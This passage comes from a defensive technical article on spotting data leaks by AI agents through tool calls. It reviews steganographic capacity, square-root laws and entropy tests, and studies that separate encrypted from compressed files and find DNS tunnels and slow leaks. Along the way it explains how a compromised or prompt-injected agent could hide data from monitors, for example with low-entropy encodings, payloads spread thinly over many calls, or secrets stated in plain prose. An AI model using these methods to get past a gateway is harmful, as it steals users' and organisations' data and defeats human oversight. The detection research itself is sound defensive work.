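| Decimal digits | 78 | 3.3 |
| Binary digits | 256 | 1.0 |

A detector with a threshold of 3.5 bits per character would never flag the last two forms. Encodings that use ordinary words, or that mix the data with filler, similarly move the score towards that of normal writing while making the message longer. Entropy per character therefore shows how densely a string might be packed, while the total shows how much data could have left. If a defender limits the total amount of data, redundant encodings leave the sender less room for the message, because a megabyte written in binary digits takes up eight megabytes of text.

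A message's total entropy cannot show whether it has leaked anything. The note to Maria is harmless, but its 74 characters, at a measured 4.20 bits per character, total 311 bits, which is more than the key contains. That figure is also too high, because measured entropy treats each letter as independent of its neighbours. Claude Shannon estimated that printed English has about one bit of entropy per letter when readers use the context, so a better figure for the note is around 74 bits.

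This better figure limits how much a perfect system could hide. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) uses Cachin's definition to show that a perfectly secure message can carry no more information than the entropy of the ordinary source. By that rule, hiding the 256-bit key would take at least four notes like the one to Maria, and hiding a one-megabyte customer file would take more than 100,000. The weather agent's choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit can carry at most one bit per call.

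Defenders can limit how much hidden data a tool call carries, without having to detect it, by restricting the values each field accepts. A field that accepts any text has room for hidden data. A field that accepts only the names of 1,000 cities can carry at most 10 bits per call, and a field with one permitted value can carry none.

### The square-root law

A sender whose model of ordinary traffic is imperfect leaves a small deviation in every message that carries hidden data, so sending more messages gives the warden more evidence. Ker's 2010 lecture slides, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describe the resulting square-root law, under which the amount of data the sender can safely hide grows only as the square root of the amount of traffic.

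Suppose that only one in ten of the weather agent's calls carries hidden content. The share of Celsius calls then falls from 60% to 51%, and the relative entropy per call falls from 0.029 to about 0.00029 bits. The deviation is a tenth as large, but each call provides only a hundredth as much evidence. The sender can therefore make about 100 times as many calls before the total evidence reaches the same level. Since a tenth of those calls carry hidden content, the sender can smuggle about ten times as much data.

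Ker's theorem considers m symbols hidden among n symbols of traffic. As n grows, detection can be made as accurate as desired if m grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes almost useless if m grows more slowly than √n. The basic proof assumes that the symbols are independent, and a later one covers sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. If the sender has a perfect model of ordinary traffic, this limit does not apply, and the amount that can be safely hidden grows in proportion to the traffic.

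A leak that stays at a constant share of the traffic will eventually become detectable, so to stay hidden the sender has to keep reducing that share as the log gets longer. Long records are therefore valuable to a defender, including against slow leaks like those researchers have measured in DNS logs. But Ker notes that nobody had good practical methods for combining weak evidence from many messages when the sender can choose how to spread the data among them.

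Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because other reasonable models of steganography allow hidden data to grow in proportion to the traffic. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) points out that this can happen when the sender, who also sees more ordinary traffic over time, uses it to improve an imperfect model.

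In a recent experiment with photographs, the amount of data that could be hidden grew much faster than the square-root law predicts. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, simulated a sender who spread hidden data over sets of 16 to 4,096 images, and measured how much could be hidden while the warden's average error rate stayed at 20%. The amount grew as a power of the number of images, with an exponent of about 0.8 to 0.85 when the sender and the warden used the same detector, compared with the predicted 0.5. At 0.85, 100 times as many images would hold about 50 times as much data. They attribute the faster growth to a sizeable group of images whose detector scores hardly change when they contain hidden data.

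The exponent usually fell when the warden's detector differed from the one the sender had used for planning, and in the worst case for the sender it was 0.13. This could happen even when the warden's detector was no better than the sender's, which is a good reason for defenders not to publish exactly which detector they run. Tool calls are very different from photographs, so the exponents themselves may not carry over.

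### Secrets in plain prose

An agent can also leak information without any of this mathematics, by stating it in plain language. After reading a confidential report, it can write in an email that a company plans to close its Leeds office in March. Like the forwarded email in NIST's example, that sentence contains no encoding for a randomness test to detect.

A warden who read the email and knew about the plan would recognise the secret at once, so this isn't steganography. Cachin's limit doesn't protect the sender either, because a confidential sentence may be extremely unlikely in this agent's ordinary mail, and the relative entropy between full messages can therefore be large. The test loses that difference when it reduces the message to letter counts. A detector that compares the text with known confidential phrases may catch a direct copy, but catching a paraphrase takes a reviewer, either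 a person or another model, who understands the sentence and knows which facts are confidential.

### What the sender has to know

All the proofs of undetectability assume that the sender knows ordinary traffic very well, so they apply to a real system only if the traffic model is accurate. Cachin warns about this with an extreme example. If ordinary messages were random bits, the prisoners could send perfectly encrypted ones and no test would detect them, but no real warden would allow letters made of random bits.

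*Information Forensics and Security* (2023) states that nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, video and similar media perfectly, so all practical methods of hiding messages in them are imperfect. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich report in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* that real systems often fail because their designers wrongly assume they can sample ordinary messages. They also show that knowing too little about earlier messages can be catastrophic for the sender.

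For example, half of the weather agent's calls may ask for Celsius, but each user probably wants the same unit nearly every time. A sender who matched the overall split but switched units at random for each user would pass a test on the totals and fail a simple check of each user's history. An outside attacker who plants a prompt injection has probably never seen the organisation's logs, so they are likely to make this kind of mistake. They also need the data to reach a particular place, and a new destination can stand out even when the contents look normal. A compromised model or tool that has handled the organisation's calls for months is much better able to avoid these problems.

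The usual square-root law assumes a detector with an exact model of ordinary traffic, which the defender lacks. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, found a parallel law for detectors with imperfect knowledge, so a defender with a poor record of normal calls should not expect the full benefit of a long log.

Random identifiers are a real-world case of Cachin's extreme example, so a randomness test can't detect a message hidden in them. The gateway can instead check whether the tool's server issued the identifier the agent is sending back.

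Defenders can also look for evidence outside the traffic. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* quotes a warning that someone could expose a user of perfectly secure steganography by finding the app on their phone. For an agent, the equivalent evidence would be altered model files or unexpected software on the server.

A warden can change messages as well as read them. According to Hopper and colleagues, wartime postal censors crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless sentences at random. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased. Hopper and colleagues also observe that a warden who could replace every message with a fresh ordinary one would destroy all hidden information. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011)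 found that when no secret key protects the hidden data, the number of changes needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the traffic, so spreading the data over more traffic makes it more fragile.

A gateway can change less than this ideal warden can, because an order still has to reach the right supplier with the right quantities. It can still put dates and numbers in a standard format, remove unnecessary fields and reword free text. Rewording would disrupt many hidden encodings, but the message in the sentence about the Leeds office would survive, because a faithful rewording keeps the meaning.

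## Experiments on files: telling encrypted data from compressed data

Encrypted stolen data is hard to tell apart from many ordinary attachments, because those attachments are compressed and compressed data also looks random. The best evidence on how often tests confuse the two comes from older security problems. One is detecting ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Many detectors raise an alarm when a program writes random-looking data to disk. Another is forensic investigation, where investigators recover pieces of files from a drive and must work out what each piece is.

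The tests in these experiments look for encryption, so a false positive is an ordinary file labelled as encrypted.

### Better compressors leave less to find

Penrose, Macfarlane and Buchanan (2013), in *Approaches to the classification of high entropy file fragments*, found that many earlier studies had left compressed and encrypted data out of their samples. Some researchers doubted that statistics could separate the two.

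Penrose and colleagues took files from a public collection of US government documents, compressed each one with four common programs and encrypted it with three ciphers. They then cut a 4 KB fragment from the middle of each result, avoiding the revealing headers at the start. They trained a small neural network to classify the fragments using results from nine tests in NIST's SP 800-22 suite. On 49,000 new fragments, it correctly classified about 91% of the encrypted ones and 67% of the compressed ones. With 8 KB fragments, the figure for compressed data rose to 82%.

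The results changed when they added 7-Zip, a program that compresses more tightly:

| Fragment size | ZIP recognised as compressed | bzip2 recognised as compressed | 7-Zip recognised as compressed | Encrypted data mistaken for compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 70% | 62% | 10% | 11% |
| 8 KB | 86% | 68% | 8% | 7% |
| 16 KB | 92% | 71% | 3% | 3% |

Penrose and colleagues called the falling figures for 7-Zip an anomaly, since larger fragments should be easier to classify. The last two columns show that, at every fragment size, the network labelled 7-Zip data and encrypted data as compressed about equally often, so it probably couldn't tell them apart. That would explain the fall, because as the network got better at recognising encrypted data, it also labelled more 7-Zip fragments as encrypted.

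This follows from how compression works. A ZIP program replaces a repeated phrase with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, then gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. Each code must be a whole number of bits long, which wastes a little space and leaves slight irregularities in the output. Newer programs often use arithmetic coding, which avoids this waste. A better compressor could use any remaining pattern to shrink the file further, so a perfect compressor's output would contain no pattern for a randomness test to detect. In this experiment, 7-Zip reduced files by a factor of 2.13 on average, compared with 1.91 for ZIP.

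Penrose and colleagues also tried compressing the fragments again with zpaq, a powerful compression program. There are far fewer possible short files than long ones, so a random fragment has less than a one in a billion chance of shrinking by more than four bytes. A fragment that shrinks more than that is almost certainly not encrypted. However, well-compressed fragments hardly shrink either. At 4 KB, the method correctly identified 76% of encrypted fragments and 70% of compressed ones. At 16 KB, it identified only 36% of fragments compressed with 7-Zip, and 22% when 7-Zip had used its strongest setting.

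### False positives on whole files

Whole files give a test more data than fragments do, but the error rates can still be very high. Pont and colleagues ran five tests on 84,327 files, using the thresholds for entropy, chi-square and serial correlation described earlier. They accepted an average byte value or an estimate of π as random if it was within about 1% of the expected value. The table gives the share of files that each test labelled as encrypted, with the compression programs at their highest setting:

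| Files | Entropy | Chi-square | Average byte | Estimate of π | Serial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG images | 0.3% | 0% | 17.7% | 23.0% | 9.2% |
| PNG images | 46.8% | 0.2% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 7.4% |
| WebP images from the web | 67.7% | 45.4% | 83.9% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| bzip2 | 38.9% | 6.4% | 40.1% | 40.9% | 14.4% |
| gzip | 40.6% | 26.3% | 47.8% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| LZMA | 51.6% | 92.0% | 86.5% | 67.2% | 73.6% |
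| Encrypted files | 76.7% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 81.3% | 88.3% |

The first six rows show false positives, and the last row shows correct detections. On LZMA, 7-Zip's usual compression method, the chi-square test flagged nearly as many harmless files as encrypted ones. The test's 5% miss rate on encrypted files is expected at the chosen significance level. The entropy test missed 23%, probably because many of those files were too short to reach 7.99 bits per byte. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but Pont and colleagues note that JPEG images typically score 7.8 or higher, so a threshold of 7.8 would flag most JPEGs.

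An image's format can affect the false-positive rate more than its content does. Pont and colleagues converted their JPEG photographs to WebP, a newer format common on websites. With lossy compression, which discards some detail, chi-square false positives rose from zero to between 43% and 77%, depending on the quality setting. With lossless compression, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. JPEG is easier to recognise partly because it contains the byte pair FF 00 unusually often, which earlier researchers used as a marker of the format.

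*Comparison of Entropy Calculation Methods for Ransomware Encrypted File Identification* (Davies, Macfarlane and Buchanan, 2022) is a larger study that covers more methods. The researchers first ran 53 tests on 320 files. They kept 11, some for their accuracy and others because detectors often use them, and ran these on 270,000 files, 5,000 for each of 42 ordinary formats and 12 strains of ransomware.

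An entropy threshold of 7.95 flagged nearly every ZIP, 7-Zip, gzip and RAR archive. It also flagged 85% of WebP images, 65% of PNG images, 48% of JPEG images, 33% of PDFs and 13% of Word documents. The chi-square test flagged at most 3% of the archives and almost none of the documents, but 37% of WebP images.

The most accurate test was NIST's serial test, which checks whether all short patterns of bits occur equally often. It classified 93% of the files correctly and missed 27% of the encrypted ones. The published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 0.6% of ordinary files. Most of these false alarms were WebP images. If one file in 10,000 held encrypted stolen data and the other files had the same mix of formats as in the experiment, the test would produce nearly 90 false alarms for each real detection.

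Some NIST tests also made mistakes on plain text. The test that counts ones and zeros in blocks wrongly flagged 69% of XML files and 28% of files in JSON, the text format many tool calls use. Chi-square and entropy made almost no mistakes on either. Text can have roughly as many ones as zeros even though it uses few of the possible byte values. A test that works well on archives can therefore work poorly on the text around them.

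Davies and colleagues tried combining tests, with little success. Serial correlation almost never misclassified an archive as encrypted, so they used it to override the other tests. This raised the accuracy of entropy from 75% to 79% and of chi-square from 90% to 91%. But their correlation threshold was so strict that the test identified only 23% of encrypted files. It rarely misclassified archives mostly because it labelled nearly everything as unencrypted. A majority vote of five tests made very little difference.

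The two studies seem to disagree about 7-Zip. Chi-square flagged 92% of the LZMA files in one study and about 1% of the 7-Zip archives in the other. File size probably explains much of the gap, since the LZMA files averaged about 290 KB and the 7-Zip archives in the first-phase sample about 6.6 MB. The ZIP, 7-Zip and gzip files in that sample also had almost the same total size, which suggests that their contents were already compressed and 7-Zip could shrink them little further. A defender should therefore measure false positives on the organisation's own attachments before relying on either figure.

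### How much difference the length makes

The chi-square score of encrypted data averages about 255 at any length. A fixed bias in the data raises the score by an amount proportional to the data's length, so a bias that adds 5 points in 1 KB adds 320 points in 64 KB. Scores for random data typically vary by about 23 points, so the bias would go unnoticed in 1 KB but be obvious in 64 KB.

Casino, Choo and Patsakis (2019), in *HEDGE*, measured this effect on network packets of 1 to 64 KB, half of them encrypted and half compressed. Their detector labels a packet as encrypted only if it passes two chi-square checks and three NIST tests. At its most accurate setting, it missed about 6.5% of encrypted packets at every size, but its false positives fell sharply as the packets got longer:

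| Packet size | Compressed packets labelled as encrypted |
|---|---|
| 1 KB | 56% |
| 2 KB | 42% |
| 4 KB | 30% |
| 8 KB | 21% |
| 16 KB | 14% |
| 32 KB | 8% |
| 64 KB | 4% |

A stricter setting reduced the 56% to 29%, but the detector then missed 47% of the encrypted packets. Accuracy also depended on the original content. At 64 KB, Casino and colleagues recognised all compressed text and program files, but did worse on MP3 and PDF files, which were already compressed before the experiment compressed them again.

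Encrypted and compressed fragments have very similar entropy. De Gaspari and colleagues calculated entropy scores for 10,000 fragments. At 2,048 bytes, the middle half of the encrypted fragments scored between 7.903 and 7.914 bits per byte, and the middle half of the ZIP fragments between 7.898 and 7.910. At 8,192 bytes, the ranges were 7.976 to 7.979 for encrypted fragments and 7.973 to 7.976 for ZIP fragments, so a threshold of 7.976 would misclassify about a quarter of each group.

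A threshold set for a particular length can still work well against some formats. At 8,192 bytes, the highest-scoring JPEG fragment reached 7.967 and the lowest-scoring encrypted fragment reached 7.969, so a threshold between them would have separated the two groups completely. No encrypted fragment of that length reached 7.99, the threshold Pont and colleagues used for whole files.

The PNG results need more caution. De Gaspari and colleagues found median scores below 3 bits per byte, which would make PNG the easiest format to recognise. But in the two whole-file studies, 47% and 65% of PNG images scored high enough for the entropy test to flag them. The choice of images may explain the difference. De Gaspari's team cites a project that created artificial pictures to fool neural networks as one source of its PNG files, and such simple pictures could contain far more repetition than photographs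 or screenshots.

### Neural networks that read the byte counts

A chi-square test reduces 256 byte counts to a single number, so it loses information about which values are too common or too rare. Each format tends to have its own pattern of these values. De Gaspari and colleagues gave all 256 counts to a neural network called EnCoD, which could learn the patterns from examples. Their first study used 200 million fragments of eight kinds. The network reached 86% accuracy on 512-byte fragments and more than 90% on 2,048-byte fragments, while the statistical tests did worse at every size.

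A follow-up, *Reliable detection of compressed and encrypted data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022), doubled the collection to 400 million fragments and the number of data types to 16, adding office documents, five video formats and two more compression programs. The network's average accuracy ranged from about 82% at 512 bytes to 92% at 8 KB. A majority vote of the NIST tests nearly matched the network at 8 KB, but not at smaller sizes. The HEDGE detector was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network, and the chi-square test's accuracy remained poor at every size.

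These averages exclude xz, a format that uses LZMA compression. On xz fragments of up to 2 KB, every method scored about 50%, no better than chance. EnCoD reached about 70% at 8 KB. It also often labelled H.264 and H.265 video as encrypted. On 2 KB PDF fragments, the NIST tests and HEDGE outperformed EnCoD.

The network was also much faster, taking about half a millisecond per fragment, compared with 100 milliseconds for the NIST tests and 440 for HEDGE. In a gateway, either of the slower methods would delay a call far more than the whole AEGIS gateway does.

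It is less clear how well EnCoD would work on new kinds of data. The archives in both studies contained only text from Wikipedia, and the training and test fragments came from the same collection. A company's archives hold spreadsheets, scans and other archives, which could leave different patterns. De Gaspari and colleagues suspect that any method using only byte counts has a built-in limit, and they advise against blocking traffic or stopping a program on the basis of one classifier alone.

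### Re-encoded and partly encrypted data

All these results assume that the test is run directly on the encrypted bytes. If a program rewrites the bytes in another alphabet, their entropy can fall below the usual thresholds. Base64 text always scores far below 7.95. Pont and colleagues cite work by McIntosh and colleagues, who concluded from weaknesses of this kind that ransomware detectors should stop using entropy. As of 2022, Davies and colleagues had not come across any ransomware that used re-encoding, and they considered it a theoretical risk.

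Base64 attachments are normal in tool calls, so a gateway that applies a file threshold without decoding them first will miss every encrypted one, even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

Partial encryption also weakens a whole-file test, because the unencrypted part lowers the file's average randomness. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) cites a method that separates unencrypted files from fully encrypted ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, but that result does not cover partially encrypted files. The paper also models how a file's statistics change as more of it is encrypted. A defender could test each part of a file separately, but tests on such small fragments would have high error rates.

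Two of the ransomware strains that Davies and colleagues tested may show a similar effect. The chi-square test identified only 1% of files encrypted by HelloKitty and 8% of those encrypted by NetWalker, compared with 99% for another strain, Sodinokibi. NetWalker and Sodinokibi use the same cipher, so the cipher is unlikely to be the cause. Partial encryption or the extra information that ransomware often adds to a file could explain the low rates, but the researchers did not establish the reason.

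Averaging over many files can hide encrypted data too. *Effective Ransomware Detection Using Entropy Estimation of Files for Cloud Services* compared average entropy across groups of 100 files. When ransomware had encrypted 50 or fewer of them, the average was hard to distinguish from a clean group's. A single stolen file among a day's attachments would change the average much less, so a defender should score attachments individually.

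### What this means for attachments in tool calls

An entropy test could easily misclassify the PDF sent to Maria as encrypted, and the risk would be greater if the agent sent a ZIP archive or a WebP image. Long attachments at least contain enough data for the better tests, but most other tool call arguments are much shorter than anything in these experiments. The smallest fragments were 512 bytes, or 684 characters in Base64, so the measured error rates don't show how well the tests would work on a 32-byte key or a conversation identifier.

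A leak detector also has to do more than tell encrypted files from compressed ones. In a ransomware study, the encrypted file is harmful and the compressed file is harmless, but in a tool call, an ordinary ZIP archive can contain a stolen customer database. Casino and colleagues note that intruders may choose compression when an encrypted channel isn't available. A perfect classifier would label that archive as compressed, and the theft would go unnoticed. Encrypted attachments can also be legitimate, such as a password-protected payslip.

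A gateway has an important advantage over a forensic investigator: it usually receives the whole file with its name and header, so the declared format is fairly easy to identify. Penrose and colleagues report that Li, Wang and colleagues (2005) recognised eight file types with about 99% accuracy from the first 20 bytes alone. But the header shows only the declared format, so the gateway should also check that the rest of the file can be read in that format.

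Knowing the format also makes the statistical tests more useful. De Gaspari and colleagues trained a separate network for each format, and at 8 KB these networks distinguished PDF, JPEG or MP3 data from encrypted data with up to 100% accuracy. If an attachment is labeled as a JPEG but its contents look encrypted, the mismatch is a good reason to hold the call for review. The same score would be little evidence of a mismatch for a file labeled as an xz archive.

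A file can pass all these checks and still carry stolen data. A valid PDF can hold scanned contracts or embedded files, and a valid photograph can show a confidential document. To check for such data, the gateway has to open the file, unpack any archives inside it and pass the contents to data-loss prevention software or a human reviewer. If a password prevents this, the organisation needs a rule about who may send such files and where, because a randomness test can't show whether a password-protected file contains a payslip or a stolen database.

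## Experiments on network traffic: tunnels, disguised connections and slow leaks

A file classifier usually has thousands of bytes, but a network detector may have only the first message of a connection, or many small requests that each carry a few dozen characters. These conditions are closer to those of tool calls passing through a gateway. Researchers have tested randomness measures under these conditions on disguised connections, DNS queries and packet timing.

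### Connections that look random from the first byte

In 2015, Wang and colleagues tested whether a censor could recognise tools that help people get around internet blocks by connecting to Tor, an anonymity network. Unlike most encrypted connections, two of the tools, obfsproxy3 and obfsproxy4, encrypt everything they send from the first byte. A TLS connection, for example, opens with partly readable messages in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the rest.

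The test takes up to 2,048 bytes from the first message, cuts them into eight-byte blocks and measures the entropy of each block. A block can score at most 3 bits, and about 90% of random blocks do because all their bytes are different. Most other random blocks contain one matching pair and score 2.75. Ordinary text repeats characters far more often. In the note to Maria, seven of the nine complete blocks contain a repeat.

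A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the block scores with scores from truly random blocks. If the difference is not significant at the 10% level and the message has at least 149 bytes, the detector labels the connection as disguised. Neither tool sends a shorter first message. The test compares short blocks with random blocks of the same length, so it avoids a fixed entropy threshold that short strings can never reach.

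Wang and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 opening messages from each of the two tools, and the same number from TLS, ordinary web requests and SSH, a protocol for remote logins. It detected all of the disguised connections and flagged only 0.02% of the TLS messages. A simpler test that compared the byte values themselves with a uniform distribution missed about 5% of the disguised connections.

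Without the length check, the entropy test flagged about 23% of the TLS messages. Nearly all of these false positives must have been shorter than 149 bytes. A message that short has at most 18 complete blocks, often too few to show that it isn't random. Many tool-call arguments are even shorter. A gateway using this test would raise many false alarms without a minimum length, but if it kept the minimum, it would never examine a 32-byte key.

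The larger trial used records of about 14 million connections on a university's networks, collected between 2010 and 2014. Wang and colleagues assumed that none of these connections was disguised, so they counted all 36,031 that raised an alarm as false positives. The false-positive rate was 0.33% for two academic departments, 0.25% for traffic between the campus and two cloud providers, and 0.24% for the campus wireless network.

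More than half of the flagged connections used TLS, and about a quarter were unencrypted web requests. Some used RTMP, a video-streaming protocol that opens with 1,536 random bytes, so the test flags every RTMP connection. Just 685 destinations accounted for 90% of the TLS false alarms, and all the false alarms on unencrypted web requests involved 357 servers. A defender could exempt these destinations, but would then have no check on data sent to them.

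The flagged web requests contained only printable characters, but their block scores resembled those of random bytes, partly because the blocks were short. About 63% of eight-character blocks from random Base64 text have no repeated characters, compared with 90% for random bytes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect that difference with 256 blocks, but usually not with 18. The method can therefore flag a fairly short encoded string without decoding it, but it will flag legitimate identifiers of the same length just as readily.

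### What a second clue adds

Another Tor tool disguises encrypted data as a web request, and most of the randomness ends up in the web address. In the small test set, these addresses scored between 5.5 and 5.8 bits per character, while ordinary ones all scored below 5.1. A threshold of 5.5 therefore separated the two groups without error.

On the campus networks, the same threshold flagged 420,795 of about 10 million ordinary addresses, or roughly 4%. At that rate, a representative sample of 5,000 web requests would have produced about 200 false positives, so the test set apparently left out a class of normal traffic. A defender who tests a new threshold on a few thousand hand-picked tool calls could also leave out a class of normal calls.

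Wang and colleagues then added a length check, since the tool always produced addresses of exactly 239 characters. Length alone had a false positive rate of about 15%, but requiring both that length and high entropy left only 264 false positives. However, the exact length is specific to one program, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple update would defeat the test. A defender looking for an unknown leak doesn't know what length to search for, but does know the expected length and format of the organisation's own identifiers, so a gateway can look for departures from those instead.

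Format checks produce false alarms too. Wang and colleagues examined nearly 11,000 PDFs in the campus traffic and found that 43% failed a structural check. About 24% were malformed, 8% were partial downloads, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as encoding or encryption. A gateway that receives complete attachments avoids the partial downloads, but it still shouldn't treat every invalid PDF as evidence of smuggling.

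Entropy tests on the first message don't detect a tool that hides inside genuine TLS connections. Wang and colleagues instead trained decision trees on the first 30 packets of each connection, using the packets' entropy, their most common sizes and the share that acknowledged received data. They also tried packet timing, but it gave more false positives, and their selection procedure always left it out. The trees detected about 99% of disguised connections when the training and test data came from the same computer and network. When the data came from different ones, detection fell to between 52% and 93%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to as much as 12%. Entropy helped partly by accident, because the disguised connections had fewer packets with any content, which changed their highest, lowest and average entropy scores.

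In an August 2015 post to a Tor developers' mailing list, Philipp Winter doubted that campus records could support the conclusions of Wang and colleagues. One of the records was five years old. A university network also probably carries less file sharing than a whole country's, and may lack websites and applications that are popular elsewhere. Winter considered the false positive rate significant because disguised traffic is so rare.

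Kevin Dyer replied for Wang and colleagues and conceded much of this. He said they had used several years of data to show that the choice of data matters, and that accuracy fell sharply when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. They planned to release their code so others could repeat the experiments on newer traffic. Dyer also thought it an open question whether a detector needs retraining for each country or city, and how often. We can therefore infer little from the campus false positive rates about the rates at a gateway for tool calls, where traffic differs even more from web browsing in 2010.

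The paper's own calculation supports Winter's point about rarity. If one connection in a billion is disguised and the detector flags 1% of the others, only about one in 10 million flagged connections is actually disguised. Wang and colleagues suggest using the quick test only to select connections for a slower, more accurate check, as China's Great Firewall does. A gateway could similarly use a randomness test to choose which tool-call arguments to decode and inspect.

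### Character frequencies in DNS queries

DNS experiments more closely resemble a slow leak through tool calls, because each request can hold little data. A full domain name can have at most 255 characters. When a computer looks up a name, the query normally reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, who can read any text before the registered domain. A DNS tunnel uses this to carry a whole connection, such as a web-browsing session, and generates many long queries, while malware that steals card numbers may need only short ones.

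Born and Gustafson (2010), in *Detecting DNS Tunnels Using Character Frequency Analysis*, compared how often each character appears in legitimate domain names, random names and DNS tunnels. In the million most popular domains, the letter "e" made up 10.1% of the characters and "a" 8.9%, much as in English. In a million randomly generated names, each of the 37 permitted characters made up about 2.7%. The gap between the most common character and the tenth most common was 6.3 percentage points for the popular names and 0.015 points for the random ones.

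The contrast remained with much less data. In 100 random names of ten characters each, chance variation widened the gap to 0.9 points, still far below the figure for real names. Born and Gustafson then copied a PDF through three tunnelling programs and analysed 100 consecutive queries from each. The most common character made up between 4.2% and 5.0% of the text, compared with 8.1% in ordinary subdomains. Characters were not quite as evenly distributed in the tunnel queries as in random names, partly because session numbers and counters hardly changed from one query to the next.

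Legitimate names don't all share one profile, however. The letters "n" and "s" made up 40% of the characters in DNS server names, because so many are like "ns1" and "ns2". A defender would need a separate profile for these. Born and Gustafson showed that names in busy tunnels look different from ordinary ones, but they did not set an alarm threshold or measure how many false alarms a detector would raise on a company's traffic.

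### Slow leaks that an average conceals

In *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017) tested detectors against tunnels and slower leaks. They used a week of logs from DNS servers run by the internet company Akamai, which received an average of 35 million queries an hour from at least 100,000 users. Into these logs they inserted traffic from two tunnelling programs, Iodine and Dns2tcp, and imitations of two malicious programs.

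Nadler and colleagues built imitations of two malware programs from published descriptions, so the tests did not use captured malware traffic. One imitated FrameworkPOS, which thieves used to steal 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot in 2014, and sent three queries a second. The other imitated Denis, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely, and sent a short status message every 1.5 seconds.

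Nadler and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. The first tracks the average entropy of recent queries and looks for a shift from the normal level. The second looks for changes in the statistical relationship between the sizes and timing of queries. They had to rebuild both methods, and ran them on less than a tenth of the traffic to make small leaks easier to find.

| Inserted traffic | Shift in average entropy (bits per character) | Entropy method | Size-and-timing method | Per-domain method |
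|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine tunnel | 1.67 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Dns2tcp tunnel | 1.68 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| FrameworkPOS | 0.10 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Denis | 0.02 | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The entropy of normal names had a standard deviation of 0.54 bits. The tunnels moved the average by about three times that amount, but the malware moved it by less than a fifth, well within normal variation. The original description of the entropy method gave no threshold, so Nadler and colleagues assumed one standard deviation. A threshold low enough to catch a shift of 0.02 would probably flag ordinary traffic constantly. Each Denis query is mostly a run of the letter A, so a single query tested alone would have a low entropy score.

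The paper's own method groups queries by registered domain and examines the last six hours of queries in each group. It calculates the entropy of all the names in the group, their average length, the number of different names and the share of queries that ask for a new name. It also measures how often the queries ask for an IP address and how much of each name consists of an English word.

An anomaly detector called an isolation forest then combines these six measurements. It repeatedly divides the domains at random until each one is separated from the rest. An unusual domain tends to be separated after only a few divisions, which gives it a high anomaly score. Nadler and colleagues trained the forest on one day of normal traffic and set the alarm threshold so that about one domain in 50,000 would exceed it.

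Grouping queries by domain keeps a small leak from disappearing in the average of millions of unrelated queries, and the long window lets evidence build up. The behavioural measurements help when entropy doesn't, because ordinary users look up the same few names repeatedly, while a program sending out a series of stolen records needs a new name each time. The method detected both malware imitations within the first hour.

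The method wrongly flagged 18 domains over six days, and after the first two days it raised at most one new false alarm a day. Twelve of the 18 belonged to security services, such as antivirus programs that look up suspicious files through DNS. These services do send data in domain names, so the method had correctly recognised the behaviour, but an analyst had to determine whether anyone had authorised it.

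To save computing time, Nadler and colleagues ignored any domain with fewer than ten different subdomains in the six-hour window. A leak of up to about 2.5 kilobytes, enough for dozens of encryption keys, could therefore go unexamined. Their method also relies on the leak going to a single domain that has no legitimate use. All the malware they surveyed worked this way, but an agent can leak data through the same email or document service it uses for normal work. Grouping tool calls by service would then mix the leak with legitimate requests, so a gateway would also have to separate calls by account or recipient.

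### Counting length instead of entropy

A lot of data can leak in six hours. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2024) proposes a faster method that doesn't use entropy. For each domain, it adds up the lengths of the different subdomains that users look up and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The total resets every two minutes. Approximate counting keeps memory use small enough for the detector to run on the DNS server itself.

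Ozery and colleagues also tried estimating the information in each subdomain from its entropy, but the results were worse than using length. Length is a crude measure, but it limits how much a name can carry. A sender who uses a redundant encoding to stay below an entropy threshold needs more characters, which makes them easier to catch with a detector that counts characters. Because the method counts each different name only once, a website doesn't accumulate a high total just by being popular.

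In one experiment, Ozery and colleagues inserted simulated leaks from 1,300 of about 130,000 computers. They tuned the detector to accept a 1% false positive rate on the training data, which set the alarm threshold at 0.7 bytes per second. That is about 84 characters in two minutes, roughly the length of two 32-byte keys in Base64. On the test data, the detector found every infected computer and wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the others. The false positive rate was lower than in training, probably because they used lists of trusted domains to suppress alarms.

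With a much stricter limit on false positives, the threshold rose to 275 bytes per second. Ozery and colleagues report that the detector still found 92% of the computers with the Denis imitation. This is hard to reconcile with their description of Denis as sending only about 35 characters every 1.5 seconds, or less than 25 bytes per second. The results at the looser settings are easier to rely on.

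They also compared four methods on a public dataset of 35 million queries from an internet provider, which contained three domains used for exfiltration. One competitor was the per-domain isolation forest described above. Another was an isolation forest by Ahmed and colleagues that judges each query separately, and the last was a compression method by Paxson and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives the number of exfiltration domains found, followed by the number of false alarms:

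| Method | 1% accepted in training | 0.1% accepted | 0.01% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of different names | 3 found, 62 false | 3 found, 9 false | 3 found, 1 false |
| Per-domain isolation forest | 3 found, 140 false | 2 found, 22 false | 1 found, 0 false |
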